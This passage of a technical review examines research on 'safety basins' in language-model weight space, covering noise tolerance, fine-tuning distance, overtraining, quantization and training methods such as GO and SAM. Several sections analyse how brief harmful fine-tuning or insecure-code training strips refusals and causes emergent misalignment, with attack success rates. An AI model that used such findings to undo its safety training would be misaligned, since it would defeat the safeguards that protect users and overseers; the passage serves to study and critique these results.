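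Earlier researchers had found that training a model to write code with hidden security flaws made it give hostile and dangerous advice on unrelated subjects, an effect called emergent misalignment. Chen and colleagues also computed a gradient direction from the insecure code and, as a control, another from safe answers to the same prompts. The model kept its general knowledge for about the same distance along both directions, but it stopped refusing harmful requests much sooner along the insecure one. They call this a geometric explanation of emergent misalignment. That goes too far, because AdvBench measures whether a model refuses harmful requests, while emergent misalignment concerns harmful answers to innocent questions.

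The stretching also limits what these plots show about real training. The longer Alpaca run moved the weights by 3.14, which corresponds to noise of σ = 0.00004. The raw scores for random noise come at σ steps of 0.0005, so the trained model lies less than a tenth of the way to the first step. The rest of the curve shows what would happen if the weights kept moving along the same straight line, far past where training stopped.

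### How far fine-tuned models move

Chen and colleagues also measured the distances between published models and how far their own training runs moved the weights. They compared all these distances with a basin radius of 251.

| Change | Distance | Share of the radius |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, brief training on harmful answers | 0.071 | 0.03% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Alpaca at the lower learning rate | 0.25 | 0.1% |
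| Qwen2.5-7B, Alpaca at the higher learning rate | 3.14 | 1.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B and its base model | 25.98 | 10% |
| Qwen2.5-7B and its long-context version | 152.06 | 61% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B and a DeepSeek distillation | 358.99 | 143% |
| Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 1,820.83 | 725% |

They write that all common fine-tuning configurations lie within the basin. The DeepSeek distillation, a model trained to imitate the answers of a stronger one, does not. It is a working model all the same, at 1.4 times the radius. (They use the same radius for its starting point, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, although the raw scores behind that figure come from Qwen2.5-7B.)

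At the other end of the table, the harmful run moved the weights about 0.03% of the radius and taught the model to begin its replies with "Sure, here is". The long-context version moved more than 2,000 times as far. Distance as a share of the radius is therefore a poor guide to whether a model still works or refuses.

All the alignment training that taught Qwen2.5-7B to chat and to refuse moved its weights a distance of only 26, so a sphere of radius 251 around the chat model contains the base model, which had none of that training. If staying within that radius were enough to guarantee safety, the base model would refuse about as reliably as the chat model.

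The distances show only where each model ended up, so they don't verify that benign fine-tuning within the basin preserves capabilities, as Chen and colleagues say they do. The run that broke refusals has the shortest distance in the table.

### Testing the noise conjecture

An appendix table allows a direct test of the conjecture that benign fine-tuning does no more harm than random noise of the same length. Chen and colleagues pre-trained a model with 127 million weights on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, using the standard optimiser AdamW. They then either added noise to the weights or fine-tuned the model on Alpaca, C4 (another collection of web pages), mathematics or code. They measured the negative log-likelihood (NLL) on OpenWebText, which was 3.05 before these changes.

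| | Column 5 | Column 10 | Column 20 | Column 35 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance for noise | 56 | 113 | 225 | 394 |
| Distance for fine-tuning | 0.56 | 1.1 | 2.3 | 3.9 |
| NLL after noise | 3.07 | 3.13 | 3.68 | 7.41 |
| NLL after Alpaca | 3.06 | 3.13 | 3.64 | 7.41 |
| NLL after C4 | 3.51 | 4.90 | 7.13 | 8.53 |
| NLL after mathematics | 3.39 | 4.27 | 5.99 | 7.64 |
| NLL after code | 3.59 | 5.04 | 7.00 | 8.07 |

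The distances come from the axis labels, which give noise in thousandths per weight and fine-tuning in hundred-thousandths. If the labels are right, training on C4 raised the NLL by 0.46 after moving the weights a distance of 0.56, while noise had to move them at least 169, about 300 times as far, to raise it as much.

The labels are plausible because the longer Alpaca run on Qwen2.5-7B would come to 3.75 on the fine-tuning scale, close to the first column here. The conjecture fails even if the labels are wrong and both scales are the same, because C4, mathematics and code all did more harm than noise in every column.

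The Alpaca row, the apparent exception, is hard to trust. It never differs from the noise row by more than 0.13 across all eight columns of the full table, and both end at 7.41. Two unrelated experiments whose distances differ by a factor of a hundred would be unlikely to produce nearly the same curve. Fine-tuning on Alpaca also did clearly more harm than noise to models that Chen and colleagues had pre-trained with other methods. A second set of noise results may have ended up in the Alpaca row by mistake.

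The C4 row is odd too. C4 is the dataset most like OpenWebText, so it comes closest to the narrow meaning of benign, yet training on it did the most damage. Training on one set of web pages shouldn't push the NLL on another to 8.53, where the model typically gives the right token a probability of about 1 in 5,000. In a separate experiment with a longer pre-trained version of the model, real fine-tuning on Alpaca raised the NLL only from 2.94 to 3.49. The later columns may come from runs that had gone wrong, or from extrapolating short ones. The first column is the fairest test of the conjecture, which fails there on three of the four datasets, with the fourth in doubt.

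### Training settings and data

Kim and colleagues attribute the damage to poor training settings rather than the harmless data itself. They varied the learning rate, the batch size, the number of passes over the data and the number of batches whose gradients they summed before each step. For Llama 2 trained on Dolly, the best combination cut the ASR from 16.0% to 4.6% and raised the score on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, from 4.46 to 4.89 out of 10. On Alpaca, the ASR fell from 18.5% to 8.1%, but the conversation score also fell slightly. Qi and colleagues had also found that high learning rates and small batches generally made the damage worse.

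Better settings also helped the newer models, but more harm remained. After training on Dolly, the attack success rate fell from 63% to 13% for Qwen2.5-3B and from 49% to 18% for Phi-3. Scores on harmless but complicated prompts also fell, from 89% to 80% and from 83% to 78% respectively, so some of the gain may come from the models refusing too much.

Kim and colleagues found that the attack success rate (ASR) was higher in runs where the weights had moved farther, and they take this as support for the safety basin. The plotted distances go up to about 6. When they added random noise to the weights, refusals disappeared at σ = 0.004, while conversational ability declined slowly. In a model with 7 billion weights, that noise moves the weights a distance of 335. If both plots describe the 7-billion-weight Llama 2 and use Euclidean distance, training weakened refusals while moving the weights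 less than a fiftieth as far as the noise that eliminated them. A correlation within such a short range doesn't show that distance caused the higher ASR, because a higher learning rate lengthens the path and may also change its direction.

Another comparison in the same paper suggests that the direction in which the weights move matters. Llama 2 had an attack success rate of 0.19% after training on 50,000 examples from ORCA, a set of detailed explanations, compared with 18.46% after training on about the same number from Alpaca. Unless the ORCA run moved the weights far less, it must have moved them somewhere safer. Kim and colleagues found that ORCA was more similar to safety data than Alpaca was, but the similarity was so low that they doubt it explains the result.

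The second comparison is between two ways of restraining training, an L2 penalty and A-GEM. In this kind of work, an L2 penalty usually penalizes distance from the starting weights. A-GEM uses safety examples to correct any step that would raise the loss on them. On Dolly, both methods ended with the same conversation score, 3.81, but the ASR was 14.4% with the penalty and 0.6% with A-GEM. On Alpaca, the penalty didn't lower the ASR at all. A much stronger penalty would eventually help, because a model keeps its refusals if its weights can't change. Still, the result makes it harder to attribute the success of Yang and colleagues' method, AsFT, to limiting distance alone.

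Without using extra safety data, Kim and colleagues got lower ASRs than the best settings had given, 2.7% on Dolly and 3.1% on Alpaca, by keeping a running average of the weights:

θ_avg ← ηθ_avg + (1 − η)θ

Raising η from 0.25 to 0.4 cut the ASR on Dolly from 2.7% to zero, but it also lowered the conversation score from 4.33 to 3.29. With η = 0.25, the original weights' share of the average shrinks fourfold at each step and is below 0.1% after five steps, so Kim and colleagues' explanation that the average retains safety knowledge from the original model doesn't work at this setting. Either smoothing out the last few steps is enough to prevent most of the damage, or their code keeps more of the original weights than the formula does.

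### Change in outputs as a predictor

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) propose that forgetting depends on how much training changes a model's outputs. They trained Qwen2.5-3B on mathematics, science questions or the use of software tools, using either reinforcement learning or supervised fine-tuning, which imitates fixed example answers. They measured forgetting with six general benchmarks. At the same accuracy on the new task, the models trained by reinforcement learning had forgotten much less than those trained by supervised fine-tuning.

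The best predictor was the KL divergence between the original and trained models, measured on the new task. It needs no data from the old tasks, so it is practical for developers, who can't test all of a model's earlier abilities.

Two models can solve a task equally well and differ greatly on this measure. Suppose a network must tell whether a handwritten digit is even, and any even digit counts as a correct answer for an even image. For one such image, the original network gives a probability of 60% to 4, 20% to 2 and 20% to 9. After training, one network gives these digits 74%, 25% and 1%. Another, trained on labels that call every even digit a 2, gives them 1%, 98% and 1%. Both networks are right 99% of the time, but the first has moved 0.43 nats from the original and the second has moved 2.74.

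Shenfeld and colleagues used a task like this to compare predictors of forgetting. They pre-trained a small network on digits and pictures of clothing, then taught it only the even-or-odd task and measured how much it forgot about clothing. KL divergence accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting. The best measures of weight change, including one that weighted each change by its Fisher curvature, accounted for 58%. In the language models, KL divergence accounted for 71%.

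They also changed the KL divergence on purpose. In the toy task, they could work out which correct labels required the smallest change in outputs, and supervised training on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. This is stronger evidence than a correlation. It also suggests that reinforcement learning causes little forgetting because it trains on answers the model already tends to give.

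The evidence against distance is weaker than it looks. The figures for rival predictors come from the toy network and don't include plain Euclidean distance. None of the six benchmarks for the language models measures refusals, and a model could answer Alpaca's harmless prompts almost as before but respond differently to harmful ones. Still, output change fits the brief harmful fine-tuning run on Qwen2.5-7B, which hardly moved the weights but turned refusals into "Sure, here is".

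### Evolution strategies: long moves, modest damage

Evolution strategies (ES), which compute each update from the scores of many random perturbations of the weights, move the weights unusually far. In *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) compared ES with GRPO, the reinforcement-learning method that Shenfeld and colleagues also used. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle, and tracked its score on HellaSwag, a commonsense test. The HellaSwag score stayed level with GRPO, but with ES it fell about 10% from its best value and kept falling after the model had stopped improving at Countdown. ES had moved the weights about a thousand times as far as GRPO, and Abdi and colleagues attribute the forgetting to this larger movement.

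They also blame the density of ES updates. About 95% of the weights hardly changed under GRPO, whereas ES changed nearly all of them. Shenfeld and colleagues had already traced such sparsity to bfloat16, a 16-bit number format that rounds small changes away. When they trained with 32-bit numbers, the sparsity vanished and performance stayed the same. Rounding might also explain why Chen and colleagues found that a learning rate 3.3 times as high moved the weights more than 12 times as far on Alpaca.

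In *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on four tasks in turn, with 100 ES steps per task, and measured general knowledge on MMLU after each task.

| After training on | ES distance | GRPO distance | MMLU with ES | MMLU with GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 77.5% | 77.5% |
| Countdown | 87 | 1.00 | 77.0% | 77.0% |
| Mathematics | 123 | 1.15 | 76.2% | 77.5% |
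| Chemistry | 150 | 1.65 | 74.6% | 78.0% |
| Reading comprehension | 173 | 1.84 | 73.8% | 78.3% |

ES moved about 90 times as far and lost 3.7 points. The order reversed on IFEval, which tests instruction following. ES gained 2.2 points there and GRPO lost 1.3. Those changes are small enough that they could be partly due to chance.

The ES distances have a simple explanation. Each step adds α times the average of N random perturbations, weighted by their standardised scores. If the scores were pure chance, that average would have a variance of 1/N for each weight, so a step would add α²d/N to the squared distance, where d is the number of weights. Random steps are nearly perpendicular, so their squared lengths add up, and after T steps

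distance² ≈ α²dT/N

With α = 0.00075, N = 30 and d = 4 billion, this gives 87 after 100 steps and 173 after 400, which match the measured distances. The weights moved as far as they would have if the scores had carried no information. Nearly all of the distance comes from a random walk, and only a small part from useful movement.

A basin radius should work for this kind of movement. A distance of 173 across 4 billion weights corresponds to noise of σ = 0.0027, just inside the 0.003 that Chen and colleagues give for Qwen2.5-7B, and MMLU performance fell only modestly. With 300 steps per task, the formula gives a distance of 300 after four tasks, or σ = 0.0047, where Qwen2.5-7B's coding score is already collapsing. Hoy and colleagues saw performance on earlier tasks clearly deteriorate in that longer run. The match is only rough, because Qwen3-4B's basin may have a different width.

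They also moved the weights along each method's direction and tested other abilities. Moving in the ES direction harmed these abilities about as much as moving in a random direction, but moving the same distance in the GRPO direction harmed them more. GRPO preserved knowledge because it moved the weights only a very short distance. Accuracy never dropped sharply along the straight line between the two solutions, so both seem to lie in one connected region.

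How much the outputs changed on the new task doesn't explain the MMLU results either. Chemistry training shifted the chemistry outputs by similar amounts, 1.42 nats with ES and 1.31 with GRPO, yet MMLU fell by 1.6 points with ES and rose by 0.5 with GRPO. The methods differed more in their effects on other tasks. Mathematics training, for example, shifted the chemistry outputs by 0.62 nats with ES and only 0.01 with GRPO. These results don't cleanly refute those of Shenfeld and colleagues, because Hoy and colleagues measured KL divergence in the opposite direction and got values that varied widely between runs.

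*Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (2026) concludes that neither distance nor KL divergence has yet been established as a general predictor of forgetting, let alone as its cause. It also notes that Abdi and colleagues measured forgetting with one model, one small training set and one benchmark, which makes it hard to tell general forgetting from overfitting. The conclusion about predictors seems right, because distance predicts forgetting tolerably well when weights move in a way that resembles noise but badly in gradient training, and little of the evidence for KL divergence concerns refusals.

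### Separating distance, direction and output change

In most training runs, the weights move further when the outputs change more, so comparing finished models can't separate the two. Researchers could separate them by editing the weight changes after training. They could start from Qwen2.5-7B, because its response to noise is known, and train copies of it on long documents, ORCA, Alpaca, insecure code and harmful answers.

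To test whether direction matters, researchers would scale each model's weight changes to the same few lengths, say 0.07, 3 and 30. They would compare each scaled change with a copy whose numbers are randomly shuffled within each weight matrix. Shuffling preserves the distance and its division among the layers but destroys the direction. If only distance matters, the shuffled copies should do as much harm as the originals. Scaling moves the weights along a straight line, which training may not do, so the researchers should also retrain a few models to end at the chosen distances.

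To test whether output change explains the losses, the researchers would scale each weight change until the KL divergence on one fixed set of harmless prompts reached the same value, such as 0.05 nats, and then measure refusals and general abilities. If it does, all the models should show similar losses, however far their weights moved. If the Alpaca model still refused less often than the ORCA model at equal KL divergence, harmless prompts would be the wrong prompts for measuring the damage. The researchers could then measure the KL divergence over the first few tokens of replies to harmful requests and check whether it rises before the refusals stop.

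## Do larger models and longer training widen the basin?

Chen and colleagues expect basins to widen as models grow, and suggest that training past the usual stopping point may widen them further. The evidence on size is fairly good, although at least two other factors could explain part of it. The claim about longer training conflicts with most of the other groups' measurements.

### Size in the Qwen2.5 series

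Chen and colleagues added noise to six Qwen2.5 chat models of different sizes. The smallest, with half a billion weights, had no clear basin. Its scores fell smoothly as the weights moved away from their trained values, much as they do in small image classifiers. The basins grew wider and clearer with size, and the 32-billion-weight model's were nearly twice as wide as the 7-billion-weight model's. This pattern held for knowledge, mathematics, coding and refusals. It fits Gan and Isola's finding that perturbed copies of larger models match the original more often.

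These widths are noise scales, and the same σ is a longer distance in a larger model. Measured as a distance, the basin radius is 251 for the 7-billion-weight model and about 1,000 for the 32-billion-weight one. A factor of two in this roughly fourfold difference comes from having more weights to add noise to, and it would appear even if the extra weights had no effect on the loss.

Equal noise per weight is therefore the stricter comparison, and the trend still holds. Under the quadratic approximation, for the larger model to tolerate twice the σ at the same rise in loss, its curvatures must add up to a quarter of the smaller model's total, even though it has 4.6 times as many.

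Measuring the noise in a layer's outputs instead of its weights would probably strengthen the trend toward wider basins in larger models. Noise ε in a weight matrix changes the layer's output by εh, where h is the layer's input, so the noise in each output number has a standard deviation of σ‖h‖. If the entries of h have a typical size of 1, ‖h‖ is the square root of the layer's width, or about 60 for the 7-billion-weight model and 72 for the 32-billion-weight one. At the edges of their basins, the output noise would then be about 0.18 for the smaller model and 0.4 for the larger one. Developers also usually start wider layers with smaller weights, so a given σ tends to be larger relative to the weights in a larger model.

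A wider basin does not necessarily mean a flatter landscape, though. Chen and colleagues observe that easy tests such as MMLU have wider basins than hard ones such as GPQA, a set of science questions, and every test is easier for a larger model. In the earlier calculation, noise changes the answer only if it overcomes the top token's lead, so doubling the lead doubles the noise needed to change the answer. A 32-billion-weight model could therefore have a wider basin just because it is more certain of its answers.

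The models in the series may also differ in how much training data they received per weight. Alibaba reported pre-training data of up to 18 trillion tokens for Qwen2.5. If every model saw all of it, the smallest received 36,000 tokens per weight and the 32-billion-weight model about 560. If long training makes models fragile, as some of the studies below suggest, overtraining could partly explain the missing basin at half a billion weights.

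Chen and colleagues conclude that larger models are also more robust to fine-tuning and jailbreaks. Their smoothing theorem offers little support for this conclusion. Doubling σ doubles the theorem's guarantee, but the guarantee is so small that it would still cover none of the fine-tuning runs they measured. In the Dolly experiments described earlier, Qwen2.5-32B ended up about as harmful as Qwen2.5-14B.

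### A small model whose basin widened

To study training length, Chen and colleagues followed their 127-million-weight version of GPT-2 through pre-training. They report that its basin widened gradually, but give no figures for the width. The run lasted 40,000 steps and used roughly 160 tokens per weight, about eight times the 20 that a common rule recommends.

One proposed explanation for a wider basin is the randomness in gradient descent, which uses only a small batch of data at each step. Theorists have argued that this randomness nudges training towards flatter regions. If so, a model could keep becoming more robust after its loss has nearly stopped improving.

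### Catastrophic overtraining

Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) reached the opposite conclusion in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*. They found that past a certain number of tokens, further pre-training can make a model perform worse after fine-tuning, even while the base model is still improving. They call this catastrophic overtraining. (The first author is Jacob Springer, not the Max Springer of the Alignment Instability Condition.)

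Their main example is OLMo-1B, an open model with published checkpoints from throughout its training. They fine-tuned these checkpoints on Anthropic-HH, a set of conversations with human preference ratings, choosing the best learning rate for each and averaging three runs. After fine-tuning, the checkpoint with 3 trillion tokens of pre-training scored up to 3% lower than the one with 2.3 trillion on AlpacaEval, a test of instruction following, and about 2% lower on ARC, a set of science questions. Overall, it performed at the level of a fine-tuned checkpoint with 1.5 trillion tokens.

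When the checkpoints were trained to handle images, longer pre-training kept improving the new skill but also made the models forget more. On PIQA, a test of physical common sense, they ended up performing worse than models pre-trained for less time.

OLMo models with 7 billion weights showed no such decline up to 3 trillion tokens. But that is only about 430 tokens per weight, and OLMo-1B's decline began at about 2,500. A 7-billion-weight model would reach that ratio at about 17 trillion tokens, so this result doesn't show that larger models avoid the decline.

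OLMo-1B's developers also lowered the learning rate as training went on, so the later checkpoints had both more tokens and a lower learning rate. Springer and colleagues dealt with this by pre-training their own models, with 15, 30 and 90 million weights outside the embeddings, on 4 to 128 billion tokens of web text. Each model had its own complete run, with a learning rate that fell to zero along a cosine curve.

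They perturbed these models in three ways:

- **Gaussian noise.** They scaled the noise in each layer to the size of that layer's weights before training, so all token budgets received the same noise. The rise in perplexity grew steadily with the number of pre-training tokens, which they call progressive sensitivity. The perplexity of the noisy model itself first fell, because the base model was improving, and then rose. With more noise, the turning point came earlier.
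- **Fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate.** The distance moved was roughly proportional to the learning rate and hardly depended on the length of pre-training. At about the same distance, longer-trained models lost more of their ability to predict web text.
- **Fine-tuning at the best learning rate for the new task.** This softened the effect without removing it. In the 30-million-weight model, longer pre-training eventually led to worse predictions of web text after fine-tuning on four of the six tasks plotted, and to worse results on the new task itself on two.

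In the last test, smaller updates make up for the model's greater sensitivity if the best learning rate falls fast enough as pre-training gets longer.

### Why learning more could make a model more fragile

Springer and colleagues explain progressive sensitivity with a simple network, the product of two d × d weight matrices. The network learns a linear map made up of features with strengths s₁ > s₂ > …, and gradient descent starting from small weights learns these features roughly one at a time, strongest first.

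Learning feature n removes sₙ² from the loss, but it also creates something for noise to damage. Each matrix stores the feature at strength √sₙ, and Gaussian noise of scale γ in both matrices adds an average loss of 2dγ²sₙ. The loss of the noisy network therefore changes by

(2dγ² − sₙ)sₙ

With d = 100 and γ = 0.05, 2dγ² is 0.5. Learning a feature of strength 1 removes 1 from the loss and adds 0.5 through noise, so the noisy network still benefits. Learning a feature of strength 0.2 removes only 0.04 and adds 0.1. Later features are weaker, so beyond some point each new one raises the noisy network's loss while still lowering the clean network's loss.

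Fine-tuning works similarly in this network. An unlearned feature stays at zero, but fine-tuning can push a learned one from s to a new strength s′, which adds (s′ − s)² to the pre-training loss. Learning the feature lowered that loss by only s², so if fine-tuning more than doubles the feature's strength, the loss ends up higher than if the network had never learned it. Springer and colleagues call overtraining inevitable, but their theorem requires this kind of strong mismatch between the two tasks and no penalty on moving away from the starting point. A penalty delays the damage, but the network then learns the new task less well.

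Curvature at the trained weights can't be the full explanation for real models. Springer and colleagues compared the measured loss with its quadratic approximation and found that the two agreed for tiny perturbations. Under larger noise, and along a fine-tuning direction, the measured loss was much higher than predicted. A smooth likelihood score can therefore rise faster than a quadratic, which also bears on the dispute about basin walls.

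### Rounding as a test of tolerance

Quantization, which rounds each weight to one of a few values to save memory, gives independent evidence because it perturbs nearly every weight at once. Four-bit quantization allows 16 values, typically spread over the range of a group of 128 weights. If the weights in a group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.02, they span about 0.1, so neighbouring values are about 0.007 apart. The rounding errors then have a standard deviation of about 0.002, compared with about 0.004 for three-bit quantization.

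For comparison, random noise lowered Qwen2.5-7B's coding score from 0.88 to 0.86 at σ = 0.002 and to 0.74 at σ = 0.004. Four-bit rounding should therefore stay well inside the basin, while three-bit rounding should come close to its edge. Actual quantization methods do better than this estimate because many choose the rounding to change each layer's output as little as possible.

Part of the rescaling objection also doesn't apply to rounding errors. The spacing between rounded values scales with the size of the weights, so rescaling a layer leaves the relative size of the errors unchanged.

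In *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness*, Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping (2025) argue that models become harder to quantize during training because of the learning rate. Two earlier studies had attributed this to the amount of training data. The 2025 paper quantized checkpoints from six families of open models, with up to 32 billion weights and trained on up to 15 trillion tokens. In SmolLM3, which has 3 billion weights, the relative increase in loss from quantization grew quickly at the start of training, stayed nearly level for about 10 trillion tokens, and did not rise sharply again until the developers began to lower the learning rate.

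Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues then tested this on their own 160-million-weight model. They trained it at a constant learning rate and branched off at several points between 12 and 82 billion tokens, lowering the learning rate in each branch, and did the same at the end of the full 100-billion-token run. Quantization error jumped every time and ended at about the same level, although the longest run used eight times as many tokens as the shortest.

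They also repeated one of the earlier studies. With that study's cosine schedule, error again grew with the number of training tokens. With a constant learning rate followed by a decay, error grew more slowly in a model with 70 million weights and did not grow in one with 160 million.

Later training stages can make a model more tolerant of quantization. In SmolLM3, training on longer documents reduced the damage from three-bit quantization. The next stage, which taught general reasoning, sharply increased the damage, and the instruction and preference training that followed reduced it again.

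### Why a lower learning rate could narrow the basin

When gradient descent with learning rate η is near the bottom of a valley with curvature λ, each step multiplies the distance from the bottom by 1 − ηλ. If λ is greater than 2/η, every step overshoots by more than the last, and training can't settle there. Halving the learning rate lets training settle in valleys up to twice as sharp. This rule holds only loosely for language models, whose optimisers adjust the step size for each weight.

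The measured curvatures fit this account. In the 160-million-weight model, Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues found that the trace of the Hessian, which determines the average damage from small random noise, stayed stable while the learning rate was constant and rose abruptly as the rate decayed.

Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, looked for the same pattern in five larger models. They added Gaussian noise to the weights and measured the KL divergence between the outputs before and after. In SmolLM3 and Apertus, which has 8 billion weights, the divergence stayed flat while the learning rate was constant and rose steeply once the learning rate fell. SmolLM3 checkpoints also began to forget much more during fine-tuning at the same point.

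Rofin and colleagues say they can't strictly claim that the decay caused this, because developers may change the training data at the same time, as OLMo 2's developers did when they moved to a steeper decay. The branching experiment is stronger evidence because the researchers chose when each decay began.

In *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Yano, Kiyono and colleagues (2026) pre-trained models with 1 and 8 billion weights without lowering the learning rate after the initial warm-up. Pre-training loss was 0.071 and 0.127 higher, respectively, than with the best schedule that lowered the rate, but after fine-tuning, the average score on three tests was 0.3 and 1.1 points higher. These gains are small, and such scores don't separate how much a model has learned from how much it has forgotten, but they are consistent with the noise and quantization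 results.

### What could reconcile the findings

Learning-rate decay probably explains some of the sensitivity that Springer and colleagues attribute to token count. Their small models all ended with a learning rate of zero, but the longer runs spent more tokens near zero. A cosine schedule keeps the learning rate below a tenth of its peak for the last fifth of training, which is 0.8 billion tokens in their shortest run and 26 billion in their longest.

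*Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (Watts, Li and colleagues, 2026), which shares several authors with the overtraining study, provides evidence on both sides. Under a cosine schedule, its 60-million-weight models became more sensitive to fine-tuning as training grew from 12 to 192 billion tokens. But the length of the learning-rate decay also mattered. When the learning rate was held constant for most of a 192-billion-token run, a final decay over 5% of training led to less forgetting than longer decays, although a 20% decay gave the best base model.

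| Study | Weights | Tokens per weight | Learning rate | Result of longer training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | 127 million | up to 160 | unclear | wider basin |
| Springer and colleagues | 30 million | 130 to 4,300 | cosine, to zero | more damage from noise and fine-tuning |
| Watts and colleagues | 60 million | 200 to 3,200 | cosine | more damage from fine-tuning |
| Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues | 160 million | 75 to 625 | constant, then decay | similar damage from quantization |

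The run in which the basin widened ended near where the 30-million-weight series began, so a basin could widen early in training and narrow later. The quantization results are evidence against this, because SmolLM3's quantization error was already growing quickly at the start of training. In Scherlis and Belrose's measurements on Pythia, the region of weights that give similar outputs also shrank fastest early in training.

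The learning rate may have stayed high throughout the GPT-2 run. Chen and colleagues write that they used the settings of nanoGPT, a public training script. Its default schedule for GPT-2 lowers the learning rate over 600,000 steps, so if they kept it, the rate was still at about 99% of its peak after 40,000 steps. A rate that high would explain why the basin didn't narrow, but not why it widened.

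Part of the disagreement may come from different definitions of width. Suppose noise of scale σ gives a model a loss of 4.0 + 10,000σ² early in training and 3.2 + 15,000σ² later. The same noise adds 50% more loss later in training, so the model has become more sensitive. But the noise scale needed to raise the loss to 5 has grown from 0.010 to 0.011, so the basin looks wider on a plot of absolute loss. The U-shaped curves of Springer and colleagues show this pattern on their falling side.

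A basin measured in σ could also widen simply because the weights grow. Weights usually start small and grow during training, so noise of a fixed size becomes smaller relative to them. Springer and colleagues kept the noise fixed and still found more damage after longer training. Their result would be more convincing if the weights grew, because growth should have reduced the damage.

Training at a constant learning rate probably changes typical-case tolerance only a little, and lowering the learning rate probably narrows the basin. It is still unclear whether the number of tokens has a separate effect. The direct evidence that longer training widens the basin comes from one small model.

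### A comparison that would decide the matter

An experiment to settle this question would vary model size, training tokens and learning rate separately. Researchers could train one architecture at three sizes, say 50 million, 150 million and 1 billion weights, on the same data mixture and at a constant learning rate. They would save each model after 20, 200 and 2,000 tokens per weight. From each checkpoint, they would also run a short learning-rate decay, using the same number of tokens per weight each time.

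They would then perturb all the models, once with equal noise per weight and once with noise scaled to each layer's current weights, and record both the added loss and the total loss. If training on more tokens makes models fragile, the added loss should rise between 20 and 2,000 tokens per weight even at a constant learning rate. If decay is responsible, the added loss should stay level over that range at a constant learning rate and jump by a similar amount in every branch. If Chen and colleagues are right, the added loss should fall as the number of tokens per weight grows.

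A test of the effect of size would compare models trained on the same number of tokens per weight, using only questions that all of them answer correctly with similar gaps between the top two logits. If a larger model still tolerated more noise in its weights, greater confidence would not explain its wider basin.

None of these studies of training length measured refusals. Giving every model the same safety training before adding noise would show whether the safety basin follows the same pattern. A first step that needs less compute would be to repeat the noise scans on SmolLM3's published checkpoints from before its learning rate decayed, which cover about 10 trillion tokens at a constant rate.

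## Can a basin be widened on purpose?

Model size and learning-rate schedules change a basin's width as a side effect. A developer can also aim for a wider basin directly, by training a model to perform well at nearby weights as well as at its own. In small models, this training reduces the damage from random noise and usually from ordinary fine-tuning too. It is much less clear that this training would hinder someone who wants to remove a model's refusals through fine-tuning.

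### Three ways to train for width

The simplest method is the Gaussian-augmented Optimizer (GO), which Chen and colleagues propose. Each training step has three parts:

1. Draw Gaussian noise of scale σ for each example in the batch and add it to the weights.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the noisy weights.
3. Remove the noise and apply that gradient to the original weights, using a standard optimiser such as AdamW.

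Over many steps, this minimises the average loss over noisy copies of the model. Under the quadratic approximation, that average is L(θ) + ½σ² times the trace of the Hessian, so GO lowers the average curvature along with the loss. It therefore targets tolerance to typical weight changes. It takes little more compute than ordinary training, because each step needs only one gradient per example.

Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) replaces the random noise with a step of length ρ in the direction that raises the loss fastest. It computes the gradient to find that direction, takes the step, and computes a second gradient there. It then returns to the original weights and applies the second gradient. This doubles the computation per training step.

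In theory, SAM targets worst-case tolerance, because it minimises the highest loss within a distance ρ. In practice, it estimates the worst direction with a single gradient step, which is crude and depends on the batch. Watts and colleagues cite theory suggesting that SAM lowers the largest curvature when each gradient uses all the data, but lowers the sum of all curvatures when each gradient uses one example. Gradients vary from example to example, so the steps that raise the loss point in many directions. Watts and colleagues used small batches, so SAM should act more like a typical-case method in their experiments.

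Continuous dropout adds noise to the activations instead, multiplying each one by 1 + ξ, where ξ is Gaussian with mean zero. This is also a kind of weight noise, because multiplying an activation by 1.1 has the same effect as multiplying every weight applied to it by 1.1. But the noise is proportional to each weight, and all the weights applied to the same activation share the same ξ. A 768 × 768 matrix has 589,824 weights, and dropout perturbs them with only 768 random numbers at a time. The method targets typical-case tolerance to this narrower kind of noise.

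### What GO did to a small GPT-2

Chen and colleagues pre-trained their 127-million-weight GPT-2 for 40,000 steps with each method. GO used noise of σ = 0.01, which moves the weights of a model this size a distance of about 113. The trained models were then tested with noise of up to σ = 0.035. Without noise, the loss on OpenWebText, the pre-training text, was 3.05 for the AdamW model and 3.11 for the GO model. At σ = 0.035, it rose to 7.41 for the AdamW model and 3.52 for the GO model. GO therefore produced a much wider basin, with a slightly higher loss when no noise was added.

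Lower curvature at the trained weights is only part of the difference. If the rise in loss were quadratic, it would grow about 12-fold between σ = 0.01 and σ = 0.035. The AdamW model's rise grew about 55-fold, from 0.08 to 4.36, while the GO model's grew about 20-fold, from 0.02 to 0.41. The GO model's loss therefore also stayed closer to quadratic far from its trained weights.

The effect also appeared in a much longer run of 300,000 steps, or about 1,200 tokens per weight. Fine-tuning on Alpaca raised the loss from 2.94 to 3.49 for the AdamW model and from 2.97 to 3.37 for the GO model, so the GO model's increase was about a quarter smaller (0.40 versus 0.55). Chen and colleagues also report that GO and AdamW models learned Alpaca at nearly the same rate, so GO did not reduce forgetting just by slowing learning.

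The paper also credits GO with better generalisation on some benchmarks, but that evidence is weak. The GO model beat the AdamW model by 57.7% to 51.4% on SST-2 and by 51.6% to 50.9% on WinoGrande, but guessing gets about half the questions right on both tests. It scored two to three points lower on HellaSwag and the easy ARC questions.

### Does noise tolerance predict forgetting?

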